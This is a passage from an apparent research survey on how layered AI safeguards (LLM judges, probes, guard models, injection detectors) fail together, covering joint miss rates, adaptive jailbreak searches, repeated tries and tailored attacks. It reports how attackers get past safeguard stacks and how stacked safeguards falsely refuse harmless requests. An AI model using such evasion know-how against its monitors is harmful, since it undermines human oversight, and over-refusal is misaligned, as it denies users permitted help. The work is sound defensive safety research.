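Two judges may miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, or because the two judges have a more specific weakness in common. To separate these explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty by the fraction of the other gates that missed it. Yang then calculated how many misses the two judges would share if their misses were independent among actions of equal difficulty.

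Suppose two judges share 29 misses, but multiplying their overall miss rates predicts only six, leaving an excess of 23. If doing the same calculation separately for each difficulty level predicts 18 in total, then difficulty explains 12 of the 23 excess misses, or 52%. Yang's actual estimates varied widely.

| Gates used to score difficulty | Primary definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
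| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Including the rules lowers the estimate because their misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. Even without the rules, the score is crude, because two judges can sort actions into only three levels of difficulty and actions at the same level may still differ. A better score might explain more than 62% of the excess, so the unexplained part isn't evidence of a specific shared weakness.

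Yang marked the actions that disguised a command, for instance by encoding it, to test whether disguise caused the judges' misses to overlap. Among actions of similar difficulty, pairs of judges shared fewer misses on the disguised ones. This result doesn't support disguise as a cause of the overlap, though the narrower version of the test is weak evidence because no pair jointly missed more than three disguised actions.

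### Does a request for human review count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. The other judges each referred between two and 17, and the rules referred three. Yang lists five conclusions that changed depending on how these referrals were treated.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, by far the best | 9.8%, similar to the others |
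| Phi between GPT-5.5 and other judges | 0.15 to 0.25, the lowest of any judge pairs | at least 0.33, like other judge pairs |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Joint misses of the other three judges that GPT-5.5 caught | 21 of 26 | 13 of 32 |
| Comparisons on the independent collection in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

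Yang calls all five reversals. That is a little strong for the equivalent layers, where GPT-5.5's advantage over pairs of Anthropic judges only shrinks by about half. But counting review as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better in every case.

The right definition depends on what happens after the request. If a person reviews the action carefully, the primary definition is reasonable, although that person is then another safeguard with their own miss rate. If nobody is available and the software runs the action anyway, GPT-5.5 provides no protection in those 47 cases. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so couldn't determine which definition is right.

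### Other measurements on fixed inputs

*WAInjectBench* (2025) gives a joint miss rate for five detectors of prompt injection in web pages. All five were run on the same 991 malicious texts, and the best one caught 27.7%. A stack that flagged a text if any detector did caught 30.8%, so 69.2% got past all five. If the detectors missed texts independently, the expected joint miss rate would be the product of their individual miss rates, or 53.7%.

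Two of the five detectors caught nothing. By Yang's measure, the other three count as 1.78 layers, not far above their floor of 1.56. About 85% of the joint misses came from three kinds of attack: pop-ups whose extra text obscured the malicious instruction, image captions without an explicit instruction, and web text without one. The detectors relied heavily on explicit instructions, so nearly all of these attacks were hard for every detector to catch.

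The detectors' false alarms hardly overlapped. The stack flagged 1.70% of 2,707 harmless texts, almost exactly the sum of the five separate rates. Compared with the best detector alone, it caught about 31 more attacks and raised about 43 more false alarms. Combining the detectors therefore kept nearly all of their separate false alarms but reduced missed attacks by less than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

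Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the errors of nine language models from seven families overlapped strongly. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Yang's measure, the nine models would count as about 2.6 independent layers.

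Kohli instead uses a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average phi between them. For nine models with an average phi of 0.39, it gives 2.18 effective votes. The effective number of votes describes how much information a majority vote contains, while Yang measures how often every layer fails.

These models weren't acting as safeguards. The official answers were the majority views of 100 people who often disagreed, so some shared errors may reflect debatable answers. Kohli also tested whether difficulty explained the overlap, measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. This measure accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the actual accuracy of the models' majority vote and the accuracy expected if their errors were independent. The items that divide people may not be the ones that mislead language models, which is another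 reason to be cautious about any single estimate of the role of difficulty.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, provides further evidence that rules and judges complement each other. A grading system that included fixed checks found 27 safety violations, and a language-model judge missed 12 of them. Giving the judge the full activity logs didn't help. But these figures can't provide a joint miss rate, because the count leaves out violations that both methods missed.

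Developers' own papers usually give only the miss rate of each safeguard separately. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes and Google's Gemini models as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same prompt about 0.7% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 8.6%.

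In one case, the separate miss rates are enough to show a serious problem. On attacks hidden in very long prompts, a standard type of probe missed 88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55%. These add up to 143%, so at least 43% of the attacks must have got past both.

Kramár and colleagues also combined their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used only for the roughly 8% of requests where the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. As with Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier, the results don't show how often both safeguards miss the same case.

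In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues' best probe, used alone, missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks. Both companies ran their safeguards on the same inputs, so they could calculate joint miss rates from their existing results.

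## What changes when an attacker chooses the input?

A joint miss rate is an average over a set of inputs. An attacker needs only one input that gets past every safeguard, can keep trying until one works, and can use the result of each try to choose the next. A very low joint miss rate on ordinary test inputs therefore doesn't limit how often an attacker will succeed.

### Repeated tries

Suppose a stack misses a share q of harmful inputs, and an attacker makes N independent tries with inputs of the same kind. Each try fails with probability 1 − q, so all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N, and

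chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If the chance q that a single try succeeds is one in a million, and the number of tries N is one million, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. It is 0.1% after 1,000 tries, 10% after 100,000 and 95% after three million. The tries don't have to come from one person. If a thousand people make a thousand tries each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is again about 63%.

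In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to show that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. They caution that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

When requests differ in difficulty, repeating the same request works less well than the formula predicts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on an Anthropic model from October 2024. Attackers tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. They succeeded 57% of the time with a single try and 80% with 25 tries. The formula predicts 82% after only two.

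VentureBeat reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, one type of attack on an agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% within 200 tries. The formula would give that higher rate by the eighth try. With safeguards, the rate within 200 tries was 57.1%. Newer models have done much better on other tests. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

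An extreme example shows why difficulty matters. If one request in a hundred gets through once in every 10,000 tries and the other 99 never do, the average rate is one in a million.

- An attacker who makes a million tries, each with a new request chosen at random, has a 63% chance of success.
- An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it a million times has only a 1% chance, because it is probably one of the 99.
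- An attacker who knows which requests are weak has a 63% chance after only 10,000 tries.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also separates these cases. When each try is a new random request, it uses the simple formula with the average success rate. When every try repeats the same request, it assumes that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The chance that all N tries fail then shrinks like N^(−α) for large N, where α describes how many requests are very hard. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many tries makes complete failure only ten times less likely.

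### Learning from failed tries

The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed try. A lock with six dials, for example, has a million possible combinations. Someone who guesses at random, without keeping track of earlier guesses, has a 63% chance of opening it within a million tries. But a lock whose dials each click at the right digit can always be opened within 60 tries. A random combination has a one in a million chance of opening either lock, so measuring that rate wouldn't show which lock is safer.

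A model's responses can give an attacker similar clues. Developers can limit the number of tries, for instance by suspending accounts, but preventing 60 tries is much harder than preventing a million.

CAISI measured how much tailoring an attack to a particular model raises its success rate. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. A developer who had tested only the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

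### Three ways to measure joint failure under attack

In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how a whole set of safeguards performs against attackers who adapt. Yang calls their study the earlier measurement closest to the tests of gates on AI agents' actions.

They tested seven safeguards on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Five are the wording filter, the token statistic, the two probes (one at an early layer and one at a middle layer) and the guard model. The sixth is a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests. The seventh, the aggregator, gives the model four slightly altered copies of each prompt and returns an answer from the majority.

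For each of 100 harmful behaviours, such as giving a particular kind of dangerous advice, two automated methods searched for a prompt that would produce a breach. Each search ran three times. The larger search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour and the smaller one tried 24. The results below are for the larger search on Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

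- **Shared vulnerability** is whether an attacker can get the same behaviours past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each.
- **Shared failure** is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. The phi formula for the joint miss rate requires this quantity.
- **The stack breach rate** is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards assembled together.

Suppose an attacker can beat a filter on 70 of 100 behaviours and a guard model on the same 70, but each safeguard catches all the prompts found against the other. Shared vulnerability is complete because both safeguards can be beaten on the same behaviours, yet none of these prompts beats both. Other prompts might, but the attacker would find them only by attacking both safeguards at once. The stack breach rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 70%.

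Shared vulnerability is easy to confuse with safeguards failing on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they measured the former in an earlier version of their work but described it as the latter.

### The no-safeguard control

The searches involve chance, so two runs of the same search don't breach exactly the same behaviours. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the larger search three times against Vicuna with no safeguards, so safeguards couldn't have caused any correlation between the runs. The search breached 74% of behaviours overall, and phi between pairs of runs was 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620.

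They then attacked each safeguard separately. For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, phi for shared vulnerability ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The study found no pair that was clearly more correlated than two attacks on an unprotected model. Only five pairs were above 0.620, the highest by 0.026, while the three control values, from attacks on the unprotected model, differed by as much as 0.094. The high phi values are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

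The safeguards don't fail independently. The search got past the wording filter for 72% of behaviours and past the token statistic for 74%. If these failures were independent, it would have got past both for about 53%, but it did so for about 65%. The control shows only that the correlation may come from the behaviours and the search, rather than from something that particular safeguards share.

Pairs that included the guard model had a much lower phi, between 0.014 and 0.110. This is weak evidence that the guard fails on different behaviours, because the search got past the guard on only 3% of behaviours, compared with 65% to 75% for the other safeguards. With rates that far apart, phi can't exceed about 0.10 to 0.13. The guard and the wording filter averaged 0.110, about the highest value possible for that pair, so nearly every behaviour that got past the guard also got past the filter.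 Only about three behaviours per run got past the guard, so one more or less could change phi considerably.

### Difficulty and grading errors

Some behaviours are easier to get from a model than others, which would make failures correlate, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each behaviour's difficulty by how often the search breached the unprotected model. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average phi of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. On Llama-2, which refuses much more readily, phi fell 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. With the smaller search on Vicuna, it fell 48%.

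A second method, which fitted a statistical model with a hidden difficulty for each behaviour, estimated the share on Vicuna at 83%. Developers evidently cannot apply one fixed share to other models and attacks.

Grading errors can also affect correlations. A language model judged whether each response was harmful, and when it graded the same response twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. It could therefore record a difference between two safeguards that led to identical responses. To reduce this problem, Alotaibi and Ahmed had the model grade each distinct response five times and applied the majority verdict to all identical responses. Two separate sets of verdicts on the same responses then had a phi of 0.926, so most of the variation between runs came from the search.

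The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader found that 167 of these were breaches, so counting the first grader's refusals as safe would have made the safeguards look better than they were. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, mostly hard-to-grade ones, without seeing the automated verdicts, and found 494 breaches where the graders had found 402. Using the human labels changed the control phi to 0.594 and left no pair above it, so the main conclusion didn't depend on the grader.

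### Safeguards that change nothing

To measure shared failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven searches against a safeguard and 100 from the search against the unprotected model. They tested every safeguard on all 800, but for only one of the three runs, so these results are less certain than those for shared vulnerability.

The wording filter and the early probe had a phi of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed the model's own response through, so each also had a phi of 1.000 when compared with using no safeguard. The token statistic blocked seven prompts, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. A phi of 1.000 would normally mean that two safeguards share a serious weakness, so without the no-safeguard comparison, a developer might have tried to make the filter and the probe more different from each other, when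 the problem was that neither did anything.

A safeguard can also block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its phi with the no-safeguard condition was still 0.965, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found a similar problem when it measured what share of the refusals credited to a guard model actually came from the guard. The share was 0% when the harmful content was in an image the guard couldn't read, 41% to 45% when the guard read the attack as sent, and 99% when testers showed it the plain request behind the attack. All three cases could look the same in a results table.

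### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer who has attacked each safeguard separately could estimate the stack breach rate by counting the behaviours breached in all of those tests. This should be better than multiplying the separate breach rates, because it doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the result of attacking the safeguards together.

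| Safeguards | Estimate from separate tests | Measured on the stack | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Wording filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and reminder prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The breach rate estimated from separate tests was too low for the six-layer stack and for all four pairs. No pair did better than its best member alone. Six layers lowered the breach rate by only about 7 percentage points compared with the best single layer, instead of the estimated 17. Similarly, on Llama-2, the search breached 6.3% of behaviours against six layers, compared with an estimate of 1.3%.

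Separate tests made the stack look safer than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but much of it may come from luck in the searches. A behaviour counts towards the estimate only if every separate search succeeds, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once against the stack. Even without safeguards, one run against Vicuna breaches 74% of behaviours, but two runs would both breach only about 67% (0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26). That 7-point difference is close to the gaps for the four pairs, which were 7 to 9 points.

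### A different search gives a different ranking

The guard model provided nearly all of the seven-layer stack's protection and looked far better than any other safeguard under the larger search. The smaller search reversed this result. The table shows how often each search produced a breach.

| Safeguard | Larger search | Smaller search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Reminder prompt | 75% | 7% |
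| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Wording filter | 72% | 24% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The smaller search tried one thirtieth as many prompts and, as expected, did worse against most safeguards. But it got past the guard on 19% of behaviours, compared with 3% for the larger search. An attacker who used both methods would have succeeded in 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%.

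Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the smaller search's attempts against the guard failed. That is only about three percentage points more than the 78% that failed against the model with no safeguard. The reminder prompt was the best safeguard against the smaller search but gave no measurable protection against the larger one.

They conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the stack, the attacker and the model being protected, and that anyone reporting a figure for how safeguards fail together should specify all three. A developer who combined the guard's 3% from one search with the reminder prompt's 7% from the other would get a number that describes neither attacker.

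### False refusals in the stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured false refusals, counting every harmless request that a safeguard or the model refused. They used 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones and 400 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse.

| | 100 matched requests | 400 OR-Bench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
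| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Refused in at least one separate test | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

Correlation helps here because the safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless requests. As a result, the separate tests suggested that the stack would refuse 60% of the matched requests instead of 81%. A safeguard that behaves differently from the others may catch more attacks, but it may also refuse harmless requests that the others would allow.

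Combining the safeguards into one stack eliminated this benefit. The stack refused 83% of the matched requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the reminder prompt and the aggregator both change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

Against the larger search, the extra layers in this stack were not worth the false refusals they added. The guard model alone had a breach rate of 3% and falsely refused 26% of the matched requests. Adding the other six layers reduced the breach rate to 2% but raised false refusals to 83%.

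These rates would be lower on ordinary traffic because the requests were chosen to look suspicious. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe's threshold to block only 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched requests. Commercial developers face the same trade-off. Anthropic set its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block a wider range of borderline requests than for earlier models, and accepted more false refusals.

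### Does correlation matter against an intelligent opponent?

Some critics argue that measured correlations are irrelevant to security. Even if two safeguards rarely fail together on test inputs, an intelligent attacker will look for inputs that make both fail.

Brown and Cox (2011) make a broad version of this argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely different failures are in systems such as nuclear reactors. Brown and Cox object that terrorists, unlike reactors, can respond to the estimates. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong.

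Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both.

If the attacker knows only these probabilities, they will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will use B 60% of the time and A otherwise. Concentrating on B then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 576,000. A defender who ignores what the attacker can learn will make the wrong decision here, even with correct probabilities. An attacker who can test prompts before using them has a similar advantage over a developer.

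The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees, which assign a probability to each step of an attack, are not enough on their own to model terrorism.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends the use of probability because defenders are uncertain about what attackers will do and when they will succeed, even if the attackers know exactly what they are doing. Calling a system "sufficiently secure" is already a judgement about this uncertainty, and stating that judgement as a probability lets others check it.

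They apply the same covariance formula that Littlewood and Miller used for software to two systems that detect intruders. Since nobody can know the chance of missing every possible attack, they suggest measuring miss rates for each type of attack. If the two detectors' misses are independent within each type, then

joint miss rate = sum over types of (share of attacks of that type × first detector's miss rate × second detector's miss rate)

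Suppose there are two types of attack, X and Y. One safeguard misses 2% of X attacks and 40% of Y attacks, and the other misses 30% of X and 5% of Y. In total, 0.6% of X attacks and 2% of Y attacks get past both. If 90% of attacks are of type X, the joint miss rate is 0.74%. If attackers notice that Y works better and use only Y, the joint miss rate rises to 2%, although neither safeguard has changed. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control this mix.

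The developer can still say that no mix of X and Y will raise the joint miss rate above 2%, as long as the miss rates within each type stay the same. But an attacker who adapts prompts within a type could raise those rates, and the 2% limit doesn't apply if an attacker invents a new type.

This is close to what Brown and Cox recommend. They accept modelling, but want defenders to consider every set of probabilities that an attacker's information might produce and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. They also want defenders to analyse the whole system instead of its separate parts.

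The objection is right that a developer can't use correlations measured on ordinary inputs to predict what an adaptive attacker will achieve. The guard model's results show that even a test against one adaptive attacker may not predict the success of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed accept this point, saying that the comparison with redundant engineering systems no longer holds when an opponent chooses the inputs.

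Estimates are still useful if the developer specifies which attacker they cover and tests the whole stack. When a known search gets through a six-layer stack 57% of the time, anyone who can run that search can do at least as well, so the developer knows the stack isn't good enough. The developer can also use the same test to compare two stacks and find layers that add no protection.

An attacker can't always make all the safeguards fail together, because the inputs that beat every one may be few and hard to find. The larger search attacked all seven layers together and breached only 2% of behaviours. The smaller search might have done better, given its success against the guard model, so the 2% applies to one attacker with a particular budget.

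### The method works poorly on strong safeguards

Measuring a correlation between failures requires failures, but on Llama-2 the larger search breached only about 15% of behaviours, even with no safeguards in place. The three values of phi for the control were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to provide a useful comparison. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the value of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. This seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna until the third run produced the two lower values.

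The search produced no breaches in 300 attempts against all seven layers on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as a failure to find an attack within their budget, not as a breach rate of zero. The stack also refused every harmless request in both collections, so the results don't show how false refusals combine.

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main model because its safeguards failed often enough to study. Vicuna is a small model from 2023, and they tested only single prompts, not longer conversations. The results may not apply to current commercial systems, where the same method would probably find even fewer joint failures. They describe measuring correlation between effective safeguards as an open problem.

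## Can pairwise correlations predict when every safeguard fails?

In general, knowing how often each pair of safeguards fails together isn't enough to calculate how often they all do, although for some groups of language models the calculation comes close. This matters because a stack can have five or more layers, while Alotaibi and Ahmed mostly compared safeguards two at a time, and many of Yang's results also concern pairs. Pairs are easier to study because two layers miss the same input more often than five do.

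### Three layers that are independent in pairs

Suppose three layers each miss half of all harmful inputs, and every pair is independent, so any two layers both miss a quarter. Multiplying the three miss rates suggests that an eighth of harmful inputs get past all three layers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the true share could also be zero or a quarter. The table gives the probability of each pattern of misses in the three cases.

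| Layers that miss | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only layer 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only layer 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only layer 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only layers 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only layers 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only layers 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In case A, layer 3 catches every input that layers 1 and 2 both miss, while in case B it catches half of them and in case C none. Phi is zero for every pair in all three cases, so tests of pairs can't distinguish them.

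Three layers have eight possible patterns of catches and misses. Because the eight probabilities must add up to 100%, seven numbers are enough to determine them all, but the three single miss rates and three pair rates provide only six. Five layers require 31 numbers, and the single and pair rates provide 15.

The same problem arises with more realistic miss rates. If three layers each miss 1,000 of 10,000 harmful requests and every pair shares 300 misses, all three could share anywhere from zero to 300. Knowing the pairwise overlaps does lower the upper limit from 1,000 to 300, because a request that gets past all three layers also gets past each pair.

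### The common-shock model

The common-shock model closely resembles the beta-factor model. With probability s, a common cause (the shock) makes every layer fail, and otherwise each layer fails independently with probability a. For m layers,

single miss rate = s + (1 − s)a

joint miss rate = s + (1 − s)a^m

If s = 1% and a = 9%, each of five layers has a miss rate of 9.9%. Multiplying the five rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.001%, but the actual joint rate is 1.0%, about a thousand times higher. Almost all of it comes from s, because a^5 is only 0.0006%.

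Phi between any two of these layers is 0.09, so a developer who tested pairs might see little reason to worry. The table compares the common-shock model with a one-factor Gaussian model that has the same miss rate for each layer and the same joint miss rate for each pair.

| Number of layers | Multiplication | One-factor Gaussian | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.47% | 1.07% |
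| 5 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 1.00% |
| 10 | below 0.000001% | 0.0025% | 1.00% |

The two models agree exactly about pairs but differ 16-fold for five layers and 400-fold for ten.

A developer who knew that the common-shock model was correct could calculate s from pairs of similar layers:

s = (joint miss rate of a pair − single miss rate²) / share of inputs that neither layer misses

In the example this is (0.0180 − 0.0098) / 0.82, or 1%. But the pairs fit the Gaussian model equally well, so they can't show whether the formula applies.

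### Chen's test of 67 language models

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models, to see whether they fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. Chen wanted to know how much a company could gain by combining them. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right, just as no stack of safeguards can stop an input that every layer misses.

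All 67 models answered 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They were all wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen then fitted several statistical models of dependence to the pairwise results and used each to calculate how often all 67 would be wrong.

| Method | All 67 wrong | Problems out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.2% | 17 |
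| Clayton copula | 2.6% | 9 |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% | 8 |
| One-factor Gaussian model | 2.1% | 7 |

The observed 5.2% was about 2.5 times the one-factor prediction. When Chen repeated the calculation on random redraws of the problems, 90% of the ratios fell between 1.7 and 3.4. To reproduce the observed 5.2%, the model would need a correlation of 0.89 instead of the measured 0.78. Credit traders similarly needed a higher correlation to match the prices of the most senior tranches.

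Using a separate correlation for each pair barely helped. Chen estimated 2,211 correlations one at a time, and no Gaussian copula could have all of them. Chen therefore used the nearest valid set, which lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74. This probably made the 2.3% prediction somewhat too low.

The one-factor prediction was also too low on other tasks. On 298 harder mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 13, and the prediction was too low by a factor of 8.3. Chen attributes most of the difference from MATH-500 to a lower correlation between pairs, and calculates that the factor would have been 3.3 if the correlation had been the same as on MATH-500. On programming problems, all 18 models failed on five of 63, and the prediction was too low by a factor of 3.1 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2).

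A grading error could produce the same pattern. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, or the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its format, every model may appear to fail at once. To guard against this, Chen kept only the programming problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. Grading errors are therefore a less likely explanation for the excess on those problems, although that excess is based on five cases.

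### Using the wrong correlation

An earlier version of Chen's analysis made the gap look far larger. It predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on only 0.16% of the MATH-500 problems, but the actual share was 32 times higher. Most of that gap came from putting the wrong kind of correlation into the Gaussian model.

The Gaussian model's correlation is between hidden continuous variables, such as how close each language model came to a wrong answer. Phi measures correlation between the yes-or-no records and is usually closer to zero. Chen's earlier version used the average phi, 0.53, as if it were the correlation between the hidden variables.

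The tetrachoric correlation, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, corrects for this. For each pair, the researcher first sets the two thresholds so that the Gaussian model reproduces the single error rates. The tetrachoric correlation is then the value of r that satisfies

Φ₂(c₁, c₂; r) = observed share of questions both models get wrong

where c₁ and c₂ are the thresholds and Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation r both fall below them. For the 67 models, the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78.

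In the common-shock example, phi is 0.09 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.23. If a developer mistakenly put 0.09 into the one-factor model, it would predict that all five layers miss the same 0.009% of inputs, instead of the 0.06% it predicts with 0.23. It would also predict a joint miss rate of 1.3% for each pair, but the measured rate is 1.8%. The developer can therefore easily catch the mistake by checking whether the fitted model reproduces the measured pairwise rates.

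Chen's paper still reports the uncorrected factors for two smaller tests with 15 models, where the predictions appear 30 times and 6 times too low. It labels these factors as overstated, but a reader who looks only at the numbers could easily be misled.

### Why the gap grows with more models

Chen drew random groups of different sizes from the 67 models and repeated the comparison for each. The one-factor prediction was correct for pairs because Chen had fitted it to pairs. The typical underestimate grew steadily with group size, reaching a factor of 2.5 for all 67 models.

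In the Gaussian model, every language model has some independent chance of answering even the hardest question correctly, so with enough models at least one will probably succeed. The predicted joint failure rate therefore keeps falling towards zero as models are added, whereas with a common shock it levels off at s.

Choosing a copula with tail dependence doesn't remove this problem. If m safeguards each miss a share u of inputs, the Clayton copula gives

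joint miss rate = (m × u^(−θ) − m + 1)^(−1/θ)

For θ = 1 and u = 10%, the probability that every safeguard fails is 5.3% for two safeguards, 2.2% for five and 0.17% for 67. It falls slowly but approaches zero as the number of safeguards, m, grows. Tail dependence, by contrast, describes what happens as a fixed number of safeguards become stricter. A common shock limits what a developer can gain by adding safeguards at the same thresholds.

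Chen compared the effects of tail dependence and a common shock in a simulation with 53 models. When the simulated errors followed a Clayton copula with a tail dependence coefficient of 0.71, the one-factor Gaussian prediction was too low by a factor of 4.0. Raising the coefficient to 0.84 reduced that factor to 2.6, because stronger tail dependence also raised the correlation between pairs, which the Gaussian model takes into account. With a 5% common shock, the prediction was too low by a factor of more than ten million. The simulation appears to use the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no outcomes, which would exaggerate these factors, but not by enough to explain the difference between the two effects.

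Chen concludes that the excess in the real data comes from a common shock. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. If each model independently had a 99% chance of getting certain problems wrong, all 67 would be wrong on about half of them without a common shock. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, s is the share of cases with a difficulty of exactly 1, and a finite test can't distinguish this from a difficulty of 0.99. The difference hardly matters for a stack of five safeguards, because either way another safeguard of the same kind would catch almost none of those inputs.

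A developer should therefore choose a model based on what they need to predict. If they want to predict how two safeguards will perform at stricter thresholds, they mainly have to decide how much tail dependence the model allows. If they want to predict the effect of adding layers, they should use a model that allows for some inputs that defeat every layer, and they need records of how all the layers performed on the same inputs.

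### The effect of question format

The models almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question. Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, and for each question, at least one model answered correctly.

Chen then removed the answer options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. Five language models graded the answers by majority vote. All 18 models were wrong on ten of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 22.0%). That share fell to 3.8% if one grader's approval was enough to count an answer as correct, and rose to 24.1% if all five had to approve.

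Guessing helps explain the difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in three million. A model that has to write an answer is much less likely to be right by luck.

However, the comparison also changed the number of models, and 18 models will all be wrong more often than 52, whatever the format. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since 18 models guessing independently would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time. But Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong option, so their guesses may be far from independent. A fairer test would compare the same models in both formats. Chen did this for average accuracy, which fell from 66% to 51% among the 11 models that took both tests, but didn't compare the share of questions that all 11 got wrong.

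### Tasks where the Gaussian copula fits well

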